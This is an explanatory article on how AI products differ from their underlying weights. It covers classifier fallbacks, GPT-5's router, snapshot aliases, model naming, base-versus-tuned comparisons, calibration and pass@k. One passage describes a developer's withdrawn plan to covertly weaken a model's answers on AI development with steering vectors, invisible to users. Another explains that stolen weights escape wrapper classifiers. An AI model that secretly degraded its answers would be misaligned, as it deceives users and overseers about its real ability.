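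Anthropic suspended access to both products soon after launch and later restored it. In August it substantially changed Fable's behaviour by changing only the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company rewrote its rules for what the classifier should catch, used them to make new training data, and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. A person who asked for help with lab results might have got an answer from Opus in June and from Fable in late August, with "Fable 5" on the screen both times. Anthropic had also changed the fallback model for biology from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.

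The claim that an operator changed a product "without retraining" is unclear unless it specifies which model wasn't retrained. Anthropic retrained the classifier, which is a model with its own weights, but the announcement describes no change to Fable's weights. Some false alarms remained by design, because Anthropic sets the boundary with a safety margin and accepts that the classifier will catch some requests that are very likely harmless.

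The next two releases kept the arrangement. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1, from September, as identical to Fable 5.1 apart from more permissive safeguards. On the coding benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The safeguards are the obvious explanation for the gap, though some of it could be noise. When a safeguard intervened, an Opus model finished the task and its work counted towards Fable's score, except on OSWorld 2.0, where Fable 5.1 scored zero on any such task.

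Anthropic's 9 November announcement, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), again describes a single underlying model. Organisations can apply for Mythos through one verification programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. According to the product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude apps still send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5, but API customers have to configure the fallback themselves.

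Readers could misread the benchmark table on that page. The column headed "Fable 5.2" gives 76.3% for the cybersecurity test CyScenarioBench, but a label in the cell attributes the score to Mythos 5.2. Fable's users can't count on that performance, because the classifiers are meant to withhold much of it. For Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, the table gives both scores, 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos, so the safeguards lower the score very little on that test.

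### GPT-5's router

In August 2025, OpenAI did the reverse with GPT-5 and put several sets of weights behind one name. It called GPT-5 a "unified system" made up of a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router. The router picks a model according to the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needs and any explicit request, such as "think hard about this". Once a user reaches a usage limit, smaller "mini" versions take over.

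On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, GPT-5's reasoning model answered 55% correctly without web access, the fast model 46% and the mini reasoning model 22%. The mini model gave false answers less often than the full reasoning model, 26% of the time against 40%, because it declined to answer about half the questions. A user who crossed the limit could therefore find that GPT-5 suddenly answered fewer questions correctly and declined more of them.

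OpenAI also continuously trains the router on usage data, including when people switch models manually and which responses they prefer. The same question could therefore go to a different model a month later, even if none of the language models in the system had changed.

Fortune (2025) reported that many users assumed GPT-5 was a single model, and that when developers complained of poor performance, many blamed the router. They may have been right, but a user can't tell from a disappointing answer whether the router chose the wrong model or the right model failed. Developers using the API could bypass the router by calling the reasoning model, its mini version or a still smaller "nano" version directly. OpenAI planned to merge the abilities of the fast and reasoning models into one model in the near future.

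OpenAI also gave a new name, gpt-5-thinking-pro, to the same weights as gpt-5-thinking, run with a setting that used more computation in parallel. It didn't repeat its safety tests for that setting because it judged the existing results to be "strong proxies". The identical weights make that judgement reasonable, but it still relies on a guess about how the setting affects behaviour.

### Refusals in the weights and blocks outside them

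A chat product can decline a request because of the model's training or the wrapper around it. When the cause is training, the model writes the refusal because post-training has made that the likely response. Training can also make a model answer only in part. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced "safe-completions", a training method based on whether the answer is safe rather than whether the request is allowed. A model trained this way may answer a question in general terms and leave out the dangerous detail. A block by a classifier in the wrapper doesn't depend on whether the model would have answered.

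Developers can sometimes tell a classifier block from a trained refusal. When a Fable classifier blocks an API request, the response contains a structured reason, while a trained refusal arrives as ordinary text. Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier without changing Fable, but correcting a behavior in the weights requires more post-training. Until then, the operator can use the system prompt as a stopgap. Anthropic found that the new model handled some conversations about suicide and self-harm worse than earlier models had. It largely corrected this by updating the Claude.ai system prompt and said it was working on a training fix for future models. A company that calls the same weights through the API writes its own system prompt, so it doesn't automatically get that correction.

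Mythos 5 lacks some of Fable's classifiers but keeps any refusal behavior trained into the weights they share. An operator can switch off a classifier without changing anything else, but trained caution is much harder to separate from the rest of the model. To study dangerous capabilities with as few refusals as possible, Anthropic needed different weights. For much of its biology testing, it used an earlier "helpful-only" version without the harmlessness safeguards. Even that version showed some tendency to hold back on a small fraction of tasks. Anthropic expected this version's risky capabilities to be broadly similar to those of the final model but didn't compare them directly.

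The line between the model and what surrounds it isn't always sharp, though. SC Media reported that Fable's safeguards begin by screening the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text. A classifier then makes the final decision on anything suspicious. Because the first stage depends on the model's inner workings, it would probably need refitting for a new checkpoint.

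One of Anthropic's original plans for Fable would have made it even harder to tell the model from the system around it. For some requests about developing frontier AI models, the company intended to weaken Fable's answers by methods such as rewriting the prompt or using steering vectors, which shift a model's activations while it runs. thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the original statement that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". The stored weights would have stayed the same and no other model would have answered, so users could not have told a deliberately weakened answer from Fable's best attempt. Within 48 hours of the launch, after heavy criticism, Anthropic replaced the plan with a visible switch to Opus.

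### What a download leaves out

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the download normally also includes the tokenizer, its chat template and a description of the architecture. It doesn't include the system prompt, classifiers, router, search or memory, which stay on the operator's servers.

Whoever runs the downloaded model becomes its operator and has to supply any wrapper. The developer can publish a suggested system prompt or a classifier alongside the weights, but the operator decides whether to use them. Trained refusals come with the file and remain at least until someone trains the model further. Anthropic could give every Fable user the new biology classifier at once, but a downloaded copy stays the same until its owner changes it.

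The same reasoning applies to weights that a company keeps private. When Anthropic assessed biological risk, it considered that a determined and well-resourced state might obtain the "unsafeguarded" capabilities of Mythos 5, for example by stealing the weights. Fable's classifiers would give no protection after a theft because the thief wouldn't be running them, so protection would have to come from the security of the servers.

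### Audits that miss the middle

Access to a model's weights isn't enough to understand a product built on it. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, point out that the software around an open-weight model can remain a black box. They argue that audits mostly examine either a foundation model alone or a finished application from outside, and so miss the components in between and how these affect one another.

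In one invented example, an employee tells a workplace chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the combined text as a mental health crisis. An open-weight model then writes a therapeutic reply, and the company ends up with a formal report on the employee. Each part might pass its own test. The language model, for instance, would pass because its reply is suitable for a crisis. Testing the whole application would reveal the overreaction but not where it began.

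Fable's August update supports this point with a real product. An audit of the weights would have found no change, while an audit of the app would have found far fewer fallbacks. But from the app's answers alone, auditors couldn't have determined whether the cause was a new classifier, a new router or a new version of Fable. Auditing the app is enough for someone who only wants to know whether it now answers questions about lab results, but not for someone who has to repair a fault or decide which company caused it.

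Neumann and Singh sort the components by whether they add information, change how the model processes it, bring in details about the user, remove content, or alter the presentation. This is a helpful checklist for an auditor, but it groups system prompts with RLHF and fine-tuning because all of them change the model's behaviour. An operator can reverse a system prompt by deleting a paragraph, but only someone who holds an earlier checkpoint can undo RLHF. An audit meant to identify who can fix a problem has to record that difference too.

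Their paper is an argument with a short survey of existing audits, and it doesn't measure how often combined components cause harm. It does explain that this is hard to find out in practice because each company usually sees only the parts it manages. The maker of the workplace chatbot may know its own database and system prompt but not how the outside service defines a crisis, while the provider of that service may never learn that its output triggers a formal report.

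## What developers' model names refer to

Someone recording which model gave an answer usually has only a name and whatever the developer published with it, such as a release note or a model card (the page describing a downloadable model). Developers write these for customers, and the names follow no common standard. The same name may refer to one checkpoint, a family of models, or an entry in an app's menu.

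### Plain names and suffixes

In its *Llama 2 Family* collection on Hugging Face, Meta labels Llama-2-7b as the base model and Llama-2-7b-chat as the chat model. The suffix "-hf" refers to the file format, not to training. Llama-2-7b-hf is the same base model as Llama-2-7b, in the format that Hugging Face's software uses. The collection also includes LlamaGuard-7b, a safety classifier.

Google followed a similar convention with its open Gemma models. Google's *gemma-7b* describes the download with no suffix as the "7B base version", and the tuned models have the suffix "-it", for instruction-tuned. A tuned model's version number can differ from its base model's. Google's *gemma-1.1-2b-it* pairs that tuned model with a base model still called gemma-2b, so the "1.1" seems to count rounds of tuning.

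Qwen, the model team at the Chinese company Alibaba, adds "Base" to the name of the base model and leaves the tuned model's name plain. It lists the training stage of Qwen3-8B-Base as "Pretraining" and that of Qwen3-8B as "Pretraining & Post-training".

| Family | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Llama-2-7b | Llama-2-7b-chat |
| Gemma | gemma-7b | gemma-1.1-7b-it |
| Qwen3 | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-8B |

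Suppose an engineer who knows Llama 2 wants to tune a Qwen3 base model on a company's customer-support conversations. In Llama 2 the plain name meant the base model, so the engineer downloads Qwen3-8B, which is the tuned model. The mistake causes no error, because both Qwen3 checkpoints have 8.2 billion weights in 36 layers and the same training code runs on either. The resulting model follows instructions well, and the engineer credits the support conversations, although Qwen had already trained it to do that. If the engineer measures how much the data improved "the base model", the result will probably be too small, because the comparison started from a tuned checkpoint.

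An engineer used to Qwen's naming can make the reverse mistake and build a chatbot on gemma-7b, which is a base model. This mistake usually becomes apparent within a few replies.

The sample code on a download page can also mislead readers about whether a model is a base model or a tuned one. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the sample code sends "What is the capital of France?" as a chat message, even though Qwen lists pretraining as the model's only training stage. For gemma-7b, the code sends "Once upon a time," and asks for a continuation.

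Developers also write one card for a whole family and attach it to every member. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* accompanies the download gemma-4-31B. It reports 89.2% on the mathematics test AIME 2026 in a column headed "Gemma 4 31B", but according to a note above the table, the results are for instruction-tuned models. The card's sample code also loads the instruction-tuned version, gemma-4-31B-it. A reader who pairs the score with the name at the top of the page will attribute it to the wrong checkpoint. Microsoft's model catalogue has the same problem with Meta's *Llama 2 7b*, where the description of a base model includes praise for the performance of Llama-2-Chat.

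A model card can also contradict the model's name. The suffix in Qwen3.5-9B-Base marks a base model, but Qwen lists its training stage as "Pre-training & Post-training". For a larger sibling, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, Qwen lists only pretraining. The most likely explanation is that someone copied a line from the tuned model's card. A user who planned to build a complete tuning process on the 9B model asked Qwen on its discussion page whether the model had received any instruction tuning or preference training, and whether its mid-training had included instruction data. The last question was worth asking because Olmo 3's base model had such data, and a correct "pretraining" label wouldn't rule it out.

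Other companies sometimes rename the models they redistribute. NVIDIA hosts a model card titled "Qwen3 8B Instruct", but the text is Qwen's own card for Qwen3-8B. The new title makes it clearer that the model is tuned, but an engineer could also mistake it for a third checkpoint, separate from Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-8B-Base. The safest record combines the full download name, including the publisher's account, with the identifier of the exact file version.

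### text-davinci-002

In 2022 OpenAI's API offered a model called text-davinci-002. OpenAI had introduced its instruction-following API models as InstructGPT, and Ouyang and colleagues had described training InstructGPT with RLHF. From this, many researchers concluded that text-davinci-002 was an RLHF model.

The AI safety company Conjecture dates its *Mysteries of mode collapse* to 8 November 2022. The title originally ended with "due to RLHF". Mode collapse here means that a model strongly favours a few outputs when many others would be reasonable.

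The author compared text-davinci-002 with davinci, OpenAI's original GPT-3 base model. Given the prompt "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 replied almost every time that there was no one answer, often giving single tokens a probability above 99%. Davinci's replies varied widely. The author then changed some words in text-davinci-002's answer and had the model continue from there. After most of these changes, the model still ended in nearly the same way, by saying that each individual has to decide.

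The two models differed in a similar way when asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Raising the temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, didn't restore the variety. At 1.4 the answers about bugs hardly changed, and at 1.9 they soon broke down into nonsense.

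The author had discussed this behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had objected to the explanation. Then several credible sources told the author that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF on text-davinci-002. OpenAI had already noted in its January announcement of InstructGPT that the models on the API used a "similar but slightly different training method".

OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with a method it called FeedME. Human raters scored outputs from earlier models, and OpenAI trained the new model on the outputs that scored 7 out of 7, along with answers written by people. This is supervised fine-tuning and involves no reward model. Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* contrasts text-davinci-002 with the next model, text-davinci-003, which OpenAI trained with RLHF.

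The recorded outputs were still good evidence about text-davinci-002, but the claim that RLHF had directly produced them no longer held. RLHF could still have influenced them indirectly. Jan Leike of OpenAI said that the highly rated samples came from a mix of previously trained models, probably with very few from base models. If some of those models had been trained with RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have learned their behavior by imitating the samples. OpenAI hadn't published enough about the samples for outsiders to check.

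The correction also left a problem with the comparison. The base model of text-davinci-002 was code-davinci-002, whose name suggests a programming tool, and not davinci, which looks like the base. Some of the difference between davinci and text-davinci-002 could therefore have come from pretraining. Outsiders had little chance of noticing this, since OpenAI hadn't yet made public the name GPT-3.5, which separated the newer series from GPT-3.

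Other researchers at Conjecture made the same mistake in a follow-up to the first post. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode collapse* at first used davinci as the base model, and added code-davinci-002 after commenters pointed out the error. With the correct base model, tuning still appeared to have narrowed text-davinci-002's answers to two random-number prompts. A modest version of the original finding therefore survived, with supervised tuning as the cause.

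The same study found that text-davinci-003, which was actually trained with RLHF, didn't share the preference for 97. Across four prompts, the base model didn't consistently spread its probability more widely than the tuned models. The study concluded that the case for RLHF being a special cause of mode collapse was weaker than many people believed, but it tested only a few prompts, and its authors said they weren't fully sure.

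A commenter objected that text-davinci-003's poems were far more alike than text-davinci-002's. The post's measure, the spread of next-token probabilities, could miss this, because a model can have many ways to word each sentence and still end every story with a wedding. A note added to the post cites OpenAI's later GPT-4 report, which showed lower-entropy (more concentrated) probabilities after RLHF. These results are compatible with RLHF narrowing a model's output, but text-davinci-002 can't provide evidence of that.

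OpenAI's model names revealed little about how the models were trained. OpenAI's *Deprecations*, a history of models withdrawn from the API, groups text-davinci-001, 002 and 003 under "InstructGPT models", although OpenAI trained the first two with FeedME and the third with RLHF. It also lists code-davinci-002 under both "Codex models" and "Base GPT models". Scale AI's article shortened text-davinci-002 to "davinci-002", a name OpenAI later gave to a base model.

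### Snapshots and aliases

On OpenAI's API, a name with a date, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, refers to one snapshot, a checkpoint that OpenAI says it won't swap for another. An alias is a name that the operator can point at different checkpoints over time. The alias gpt-4-turbo-preview, for example, pointed to the snapshot gpt-4-0125-preview. The alias chatgpt-4o-latest followed the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, so the weights behind it could change whenever OpenAI updated the app.

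When OpenAI cut the price of its o3 model in June 2025, some customers suspected that it had swapped in a cheaper one. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, quoted a reply from Ted Sanders, a research manager at OpenAI. Sanders said the weights were the same, that OpenAI would release a changed model under a new API name, and that it never changed API models silently. He gave chatgpt-4o-latest as "an explicit exception". Customers can't inspect the weights, so they have to trust OpenAI on this, but breaking the promise would seriously damage OpenAI's standing with the developers who depend on it.

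A base model's name could also come to refer to a different model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* called ada, babbage, curie and davinci "stable model names", but announced that from 4 January 2024 applications using them would automatically get new models, with davinci replaced by davinci-002. An experiment that called "davinci" in December 2023 and again in February 2024 would have compared two base models under one name.

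Sometimes the model people are using has no dated name. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe an update to GPT-4o on 27 March 2025 that reached ChatGPT and chatgpt-4o-latest immediately. OpenAI planned to bring the improvements to a dated API model "in the coming weeks". Until then, researchers could test the new version but could not be sure of getting the same version if they repeated the test later.

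In ChatGPT, users could not choose a snapshot. OpenAI updated GPT-4o there in August, September and November 2024, then in January, March and April 2025, but the menu still showed "GPT-4o". OpenAI wrote of the August update that it would like to explain exactly how the responses differed, but that measuring and communicating such differences was still a research problem. The January update moved the training cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024. GPT-4o could therefore have failed a test about events in the spring of 2024 the week before that update and passed it the week after.

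The release notes are more useful when they identify the layer that changed. OpenAI's entry for 22 January 2026, on making GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, is headed "Personality System Prompt Update". On 10 January OpenAI had lowered the thinking time for two settings of GPT-5.2 Thinking and accidentally lowered a third, "Extended", which it restored on 4 February. Until then, Extended users got less computation per question under an unchanged name. An entry from 10 February announces an update to GPT-5.2 Instant in ChatGPT and the API that made its tone "more measured and grounded", but doesn't specify whether OpenAI had changed the weights, the instructions or both.

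A developer can also announce one model and release another under the same name. OpenAI published results for o3 in December 2024, but the o3 it released in April 2025 had substantially different scores. The organisation behind ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, confirmed that the public model differed from the one it had tested. According to *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the December result had also used about 100 times as much computation on that benchmark. The difference between the two scores therefore reflects changes in both the model and the amount of computation. The group guessed that OpenAI had built the first o3 on GPT-4o and the second on GPT-4.1, but OpenAI hadn't disclosed either base.

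### GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT

OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would remove GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. The company wrote that there were "no changes at this time" in the API, so an app built on gpt-4o-2024-08-06 would keep working.

OpenAI had already scheduled the separate removal of the alias chatgpt-4o-latest from the API for 17 February. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reported that plan and explained that other versions of GPT-4o would stay on the API, although its title seemed to cover the whole model. VentureBeat also corrected an earlier claim that the change would affect developers who used the model for images and sound, since the alias handled only text chat.

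The distinction mattered to people who missed GPT-4o. Many had valued its warmth, and OpenAI had already brought it back once after complaints in 2025. After 17 February, GPT-4o was still available through the API, but not necessarily the same version they had used in ChatGPT. The two dated text snapshots that OpenAI later scheduled for shutdown come from August and November 2024, before the 2025 updates to the ChatGPT version. Anyone who used one of them to recreate the old chat would also have lacked ChatGPT's system prompt and memory.

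OpenAI didn't announce the end of those snapshots until 14 October 2026. It now lists them as "deprecated", which means customers can use them until a shutdown date, in this case 14 January 2027. After shutdown, a model no longer accepts requests through the standard API, but some customers may be able to keep using it by paying for dedicated capacity. Neither deprecation nor shutdown requires OpenAI to delete the weights.

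Customers' fine-tuned models follow the shutdown schedule of what OpenAI calls their "underlying base models". Here "base" means whatever checkpoint the customer started from. GPT-4o was already tuned, so when a customer fine-tunes it, it is a base model in OpenAI's sense but not in the usual sense.

Retiring a model can also change which model answers partway through a conversation. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, existing conversations automatically continued with a newer model. A transcript from that month may contain answers from two models even though the user never switched, so anyone using it as evidence needs the date of each message.

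### Llama 4 Maverick on the leaderboard

In April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its second-place score of 1417 on LMArena. LMArena is a public leaderboard where visitors see two anonymous answers to their question and vote for the better one.

LMArena's score for Maverick came from Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, a version that Meta had tuned for conversation, while the version people could download was Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct. Meta's announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", but readers could easily miss those words in a post about the release of Maverick. After users noticed that the two models wrote very differently, LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customised to appeal to voters. LMArena then added the released version, which ranked 32nd in the days that followed.

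Meta replied that it experiments with all types of custom variants. It described the experimental version as optimised for chat and said that developers could now adapt the open release to their own needs. A Meta executive also denied that the company had trained its models on benchmark test sets. That was a separate accusation, because a model can do well with voters who like a chatty style without having learned any test answers.

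The experiment was probably as ordinary as Meta's reply makes it sound, since developers often tune several checkpoints from the same base. But customers choosing a model to download needed that model's score, and Meta had advertised a different model's score under the same name. Both models were tuned, so even the label "Llama 4 Maverick, tuned" wouldn't have distinguished them.

### A full designation

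A useful record has to name the checkpoint and describe how the tester reached it. The table gives two examples. In the first, a researcher runs an open model on their own computer with only the software it needs to chat. In the second, a subscriber asks GPT-4o a question in ChatGPT the day after the March 2025 update.

| Field | Olmo 3 on a researcher's computer | GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
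| Developer | Ai2 | OpenAI |
| Base checkpoint | Olmo-3-1025-7B | **Not public** |
| Tuning | Instruction tuning, DPO, then reinforcement learning; data and code published | **Not public in detail** |
| Snapshot | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, plus the identifier of the file version | Update of 27 March 2025, also served as chatgpt-4o-latest; **no dated name** |
| Access route | Local software, with its version and settings | ChatGPT website, paid plan; **some settings not public** |
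| System prompt | Full text, or "none" | **Not public**, apart from the user's own custom instructions |
| Tools | None | List of the features switched on, such as memory or search |
| Safeguards | Trained refusals only | Trained refusals; **separate classifiers not public in detail** |
| Date | 1 December 2026 | 28 March 2025 |

Entering "not public" is better than leaving a field blank, because a later reader could take a blank to mean "none". With the first record, another researcher can load the same weights and send them the same text. The second record doesn't make that possible, but it is much more precise than "ChatGPT", which is all a study of, say, the product's political leanings might otherwise report.

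Outsiders can sometimes narrow down a missing entry in the record. AI Futures Project inferred which OpenAI models shared a base from the end dates of their training data and their API prices. It assumed that tuning can't change the end date, and used price as a rough guide to model size. By the same reasoning, the January 2025 update to GPT-4o, which moved the end date by seven months, may have involved further pretraining and thus a new base checkpoint under the old name. The record should mark this as an inference.

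The date is especially useful when other fields are missing. Suppose the subscriber repeats the question on 13 May 2025 and gets a different answer, though the menu still shows GPT-4o. Since the first answer, OpenAI had updated the model on 25 April, reversed that update on 29 April, and edited its system instructions on 12 May so that it would call the image generator when asked for a picture. Of these announced changes, only the edit to the instructions was still in force. It's an unlikely cause if the question had nothing to do with images, which leaves an unannounced change or the ordinary randomness of generation. Asking the question several times on each date would have helped to tell those two apart.

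## Experiments comparing base and tuned models

When a developer releases a base model together with the models tuned from it, researchers can give them all the same test and see what the tuning changed. In the best-known early comparison, Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. Those two models differ in size as well as tuning. Comparing models of the same size isolates the effect of tuning better, and the contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time.

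Neither result shows that tuning added knowledge to the model. The contractors judged responses to instructions, so a small model that carries out a request can beat a large one that merely continues its text, regardless of which model could have supplied more facts.

### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers to which it gives an 80% probability should be correct. On a multiple-choice test, the model computes a probability for each option, so researchers can read the probabilities directly from its output.

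The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by probability, so that answers near 90% go in one bin and answers near 60% in another, and then compute

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $n_b$ is the number in bin $b$, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of those that are correct, and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average probability. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers a probability of 90%, but 45 of those (75%) are right. It gives the other 40 a probability of 60%, and 24 (60%) are right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

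In its 2023 report on GPT-4, OpenAI disclosed that the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that tuning had made it much less so. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites that report for a general pattern, in which instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when accuracy improves. Outsiders couldn't download either GPT-4 checkpoint to check, but open model families allow the same comparison. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) made it for seven pairs of models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. Three of the pairs show the pattern:

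| Model | Base accuracy | Base ECE | Tuned accuracy | Tuned ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.9% | 0.02 | 29.8% | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 49.4% | 0.04 | 47.8% | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.6% | 0.06 | 43.1% | 0.45 |

Tuning hardly changed accuracy but made calibration much worse. If the tuned Gemma 3 27B's calibration errors were all overconfidence, it assigned an average probability of about 96% to its answers, fewer than half of which were correct. A low expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't make a model useful. The smallest base model in the study, Gemma 3 1B, had an ECE of 0.07 but answered only 11.2% of the questions correctly, which is close to guessing on a test with up to ten options per question.

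The chat template accounts for some of the loss of calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which it tests with and without the template. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average and ECE by 13.1 points. Adding the template raised them by a further 1.1 and 2.7 points, respectively. So roughly five-sixths of the increase in ECE came from the new weights, and the rest came from the template, which an engineer can change in software. The increase from tuning is far smaller than the 27 to 62 points in the MMLU-Pro study, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for another model.

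Part of the explanation is what each kind of training rewards. The pretraining loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match real frequencies. If the model can't tell apart a group of questions where option A is right 70% of the time and option B 30%, its best prediction is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. If reinforcement learning then gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. With a KL penalty of $\beta = 0.25$, the optimal model multiplies the odds of A by $e^{0.4/0.25}$, or about 5, which raises its probability for A to 0.92. Answers sampled from the model are now right 67% of the time instead of 58%, but the model gives a probability of 92% to an answer that is right 70% of the time.

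Instruction tuning keeps the pretraining loss, yet *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that it made open models visibly overconfident, whichever dataset the developer had used. The paper treats this as a generalisation problem, since the test questions differ from the tuning examples. Its partial remedy is label smoothing, in which the training target gives a little probability to every token instead of all of it to the one in the example. This reduced calibration error with almost no effect on accuracy.

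Tuning can also make a model more sensitive to wording. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) gave paraphrased questions to the base and chat versions of Llama 2, and the chat model's answers depended more on which paraphrase it received. A test that uses only one wording may therefore be less reliable for a tuned model than for its base model.

### Scores after each stage of Olmo 3

Comparing a base model with the finished product shows the combined effect of all the tuning. Because Ai2 released a checkpoint for every stage of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues could report at which stage each score changed.

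The largest jump in mathematics came before any tuning. On Ai2's mathematics tests for base models, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 23.5 after pretraining, 59.8 after mid-training and 54.4 after the long-context extension. Its code score went from 19.8 to 31.9 and then 30.6. Its score on multiple-choice questions outside science rose less, from 71.9 to 78.2, and stayed there. Mid-training used 100 billion tokens, under 2% of the total, but more than doubled the mathematics score of the model Ai2 then released as a base model.

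The tuned checkpoints took a different set of tests. The table gives selected scores for the two main branches at the same model size.

| Test | Think SFT | Think DPO | Think final | Instruct SFT | Instruct DPO | Instruct final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 | 7.2 | 20.4 | 32.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 |
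| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 | 81.7 | 82.0 | 85.6 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 74.9 | 74.8 | 77.8 | 67.1 | 69.1 | 69.1 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 20.8 | 24.7 | 23.7 | 16.5 | 20.7 | 14.1 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, rated by a model) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |

In the Think branch, the model got better at following checkable instructions only with reinforcement learning, which is unsurprising because that stage rewarded it directly. In the Instruct branch, the chat score doubled with DPO and then slipped. Factual recall, measured by PopQA, rose with DPO in both branches, but in Instruct it fell by 6.6 points in the last stage. That drop is far larger than the normal difference between repeated PopQA runs, which is less than 0.2 points.

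Findings from one branch may not hold in another. Programming performance improved with DPO in Think and with reinforcement learning in Instruct, so the claim that DPO improves coding would be fair for Think but wrong for Instruct, even though both branches come from the same base model and team and use largely the same methods.

Ettinger and colleagues began instruction tuning for the Instruct branch from the Think SFT checkpoint rather than the base model, because this raised the average score of a trial version by 3.3 points. The model that scored 7.2 on AIME was therefore trained from one that scored 57.6. The extra training taught it to answer briefly, without a thinking trace, and it then solved far fewer competition problems. Such models solve these problems by writing long derivations, so the drop is not good evidence that the model forgot most of its mathematics.

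The difference between Olmo's base model and Instruct SFT includes two rounds of instruction tuning, so a study that attributed all of it to the Instruct data would be wrong. *Represented but misread* (2026), which follows several open models through post-training, describes Think and Instruct as two lines that start from the same base model. That is true of their ancestry, but a researcher who reads only this description could easily miss the two rounds of tuning.

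The effect of one stage can depend on another, so their contributions can't simply be added up. Reinforcement learning helped more after DPO than directly after instruction tuning. For Instruct, the team also filtered its DPO data to favour short answers, which lowered the mathematics scores at that stage but led to a better model after reinforcement learning. Results also depend on how long a stage runs. When the team ran reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter Think model for about three times as many steps, its score on IFBench, a harder test of following instructions, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, while its AlpacaEval score fell from 74.2 to 69.1.

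Developers also order the stages differently. Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning before DPO, so its "RL checkpoint" comes from a different point in the process than Olmo's.

Liu and colleagues at AMD report an average score of 76.7 for the base version of Instella-MoE, a newer model, and 73.2 for the final Think version. These averages come from different tests, so the lower Think score doesn't show that tuning made the model worse. The base average covers standard pretraining benchmarks, while the Think average covers tests of reasoning, mathematics, coding, chat and following instructions.

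### Does tuning add ability or draw it out?

One view is that tuning improves scores by making a model reliably solve problems the base model could already solve. The other is that tuning, especially reinforcement learning, can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before. A score based on one attempt per problem can't distinguish the two, because a base model may fail on its first attempt and succeed on its fiftieth.

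Researchers therefore use pass@k. The model makes $k$ attempts at a problem, and the problem counts as solved if at least one attempt is correct. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the first on 10% of attempts and the second on 2%. After reinforcement learning, the model solves the first on 90% of attempts and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem ($k=1$), the tuned model averages 45% and the base model 6%. With 256 attempts per problem ($k=256$), the base model almost certainly solves both, while the tuned model still solves only the first and scores 50%.

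Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, repeatedly found this kind of crossover when they compared models before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models scored higher at small $k$, but the starting models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at $k=128$. In one training run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 fell.

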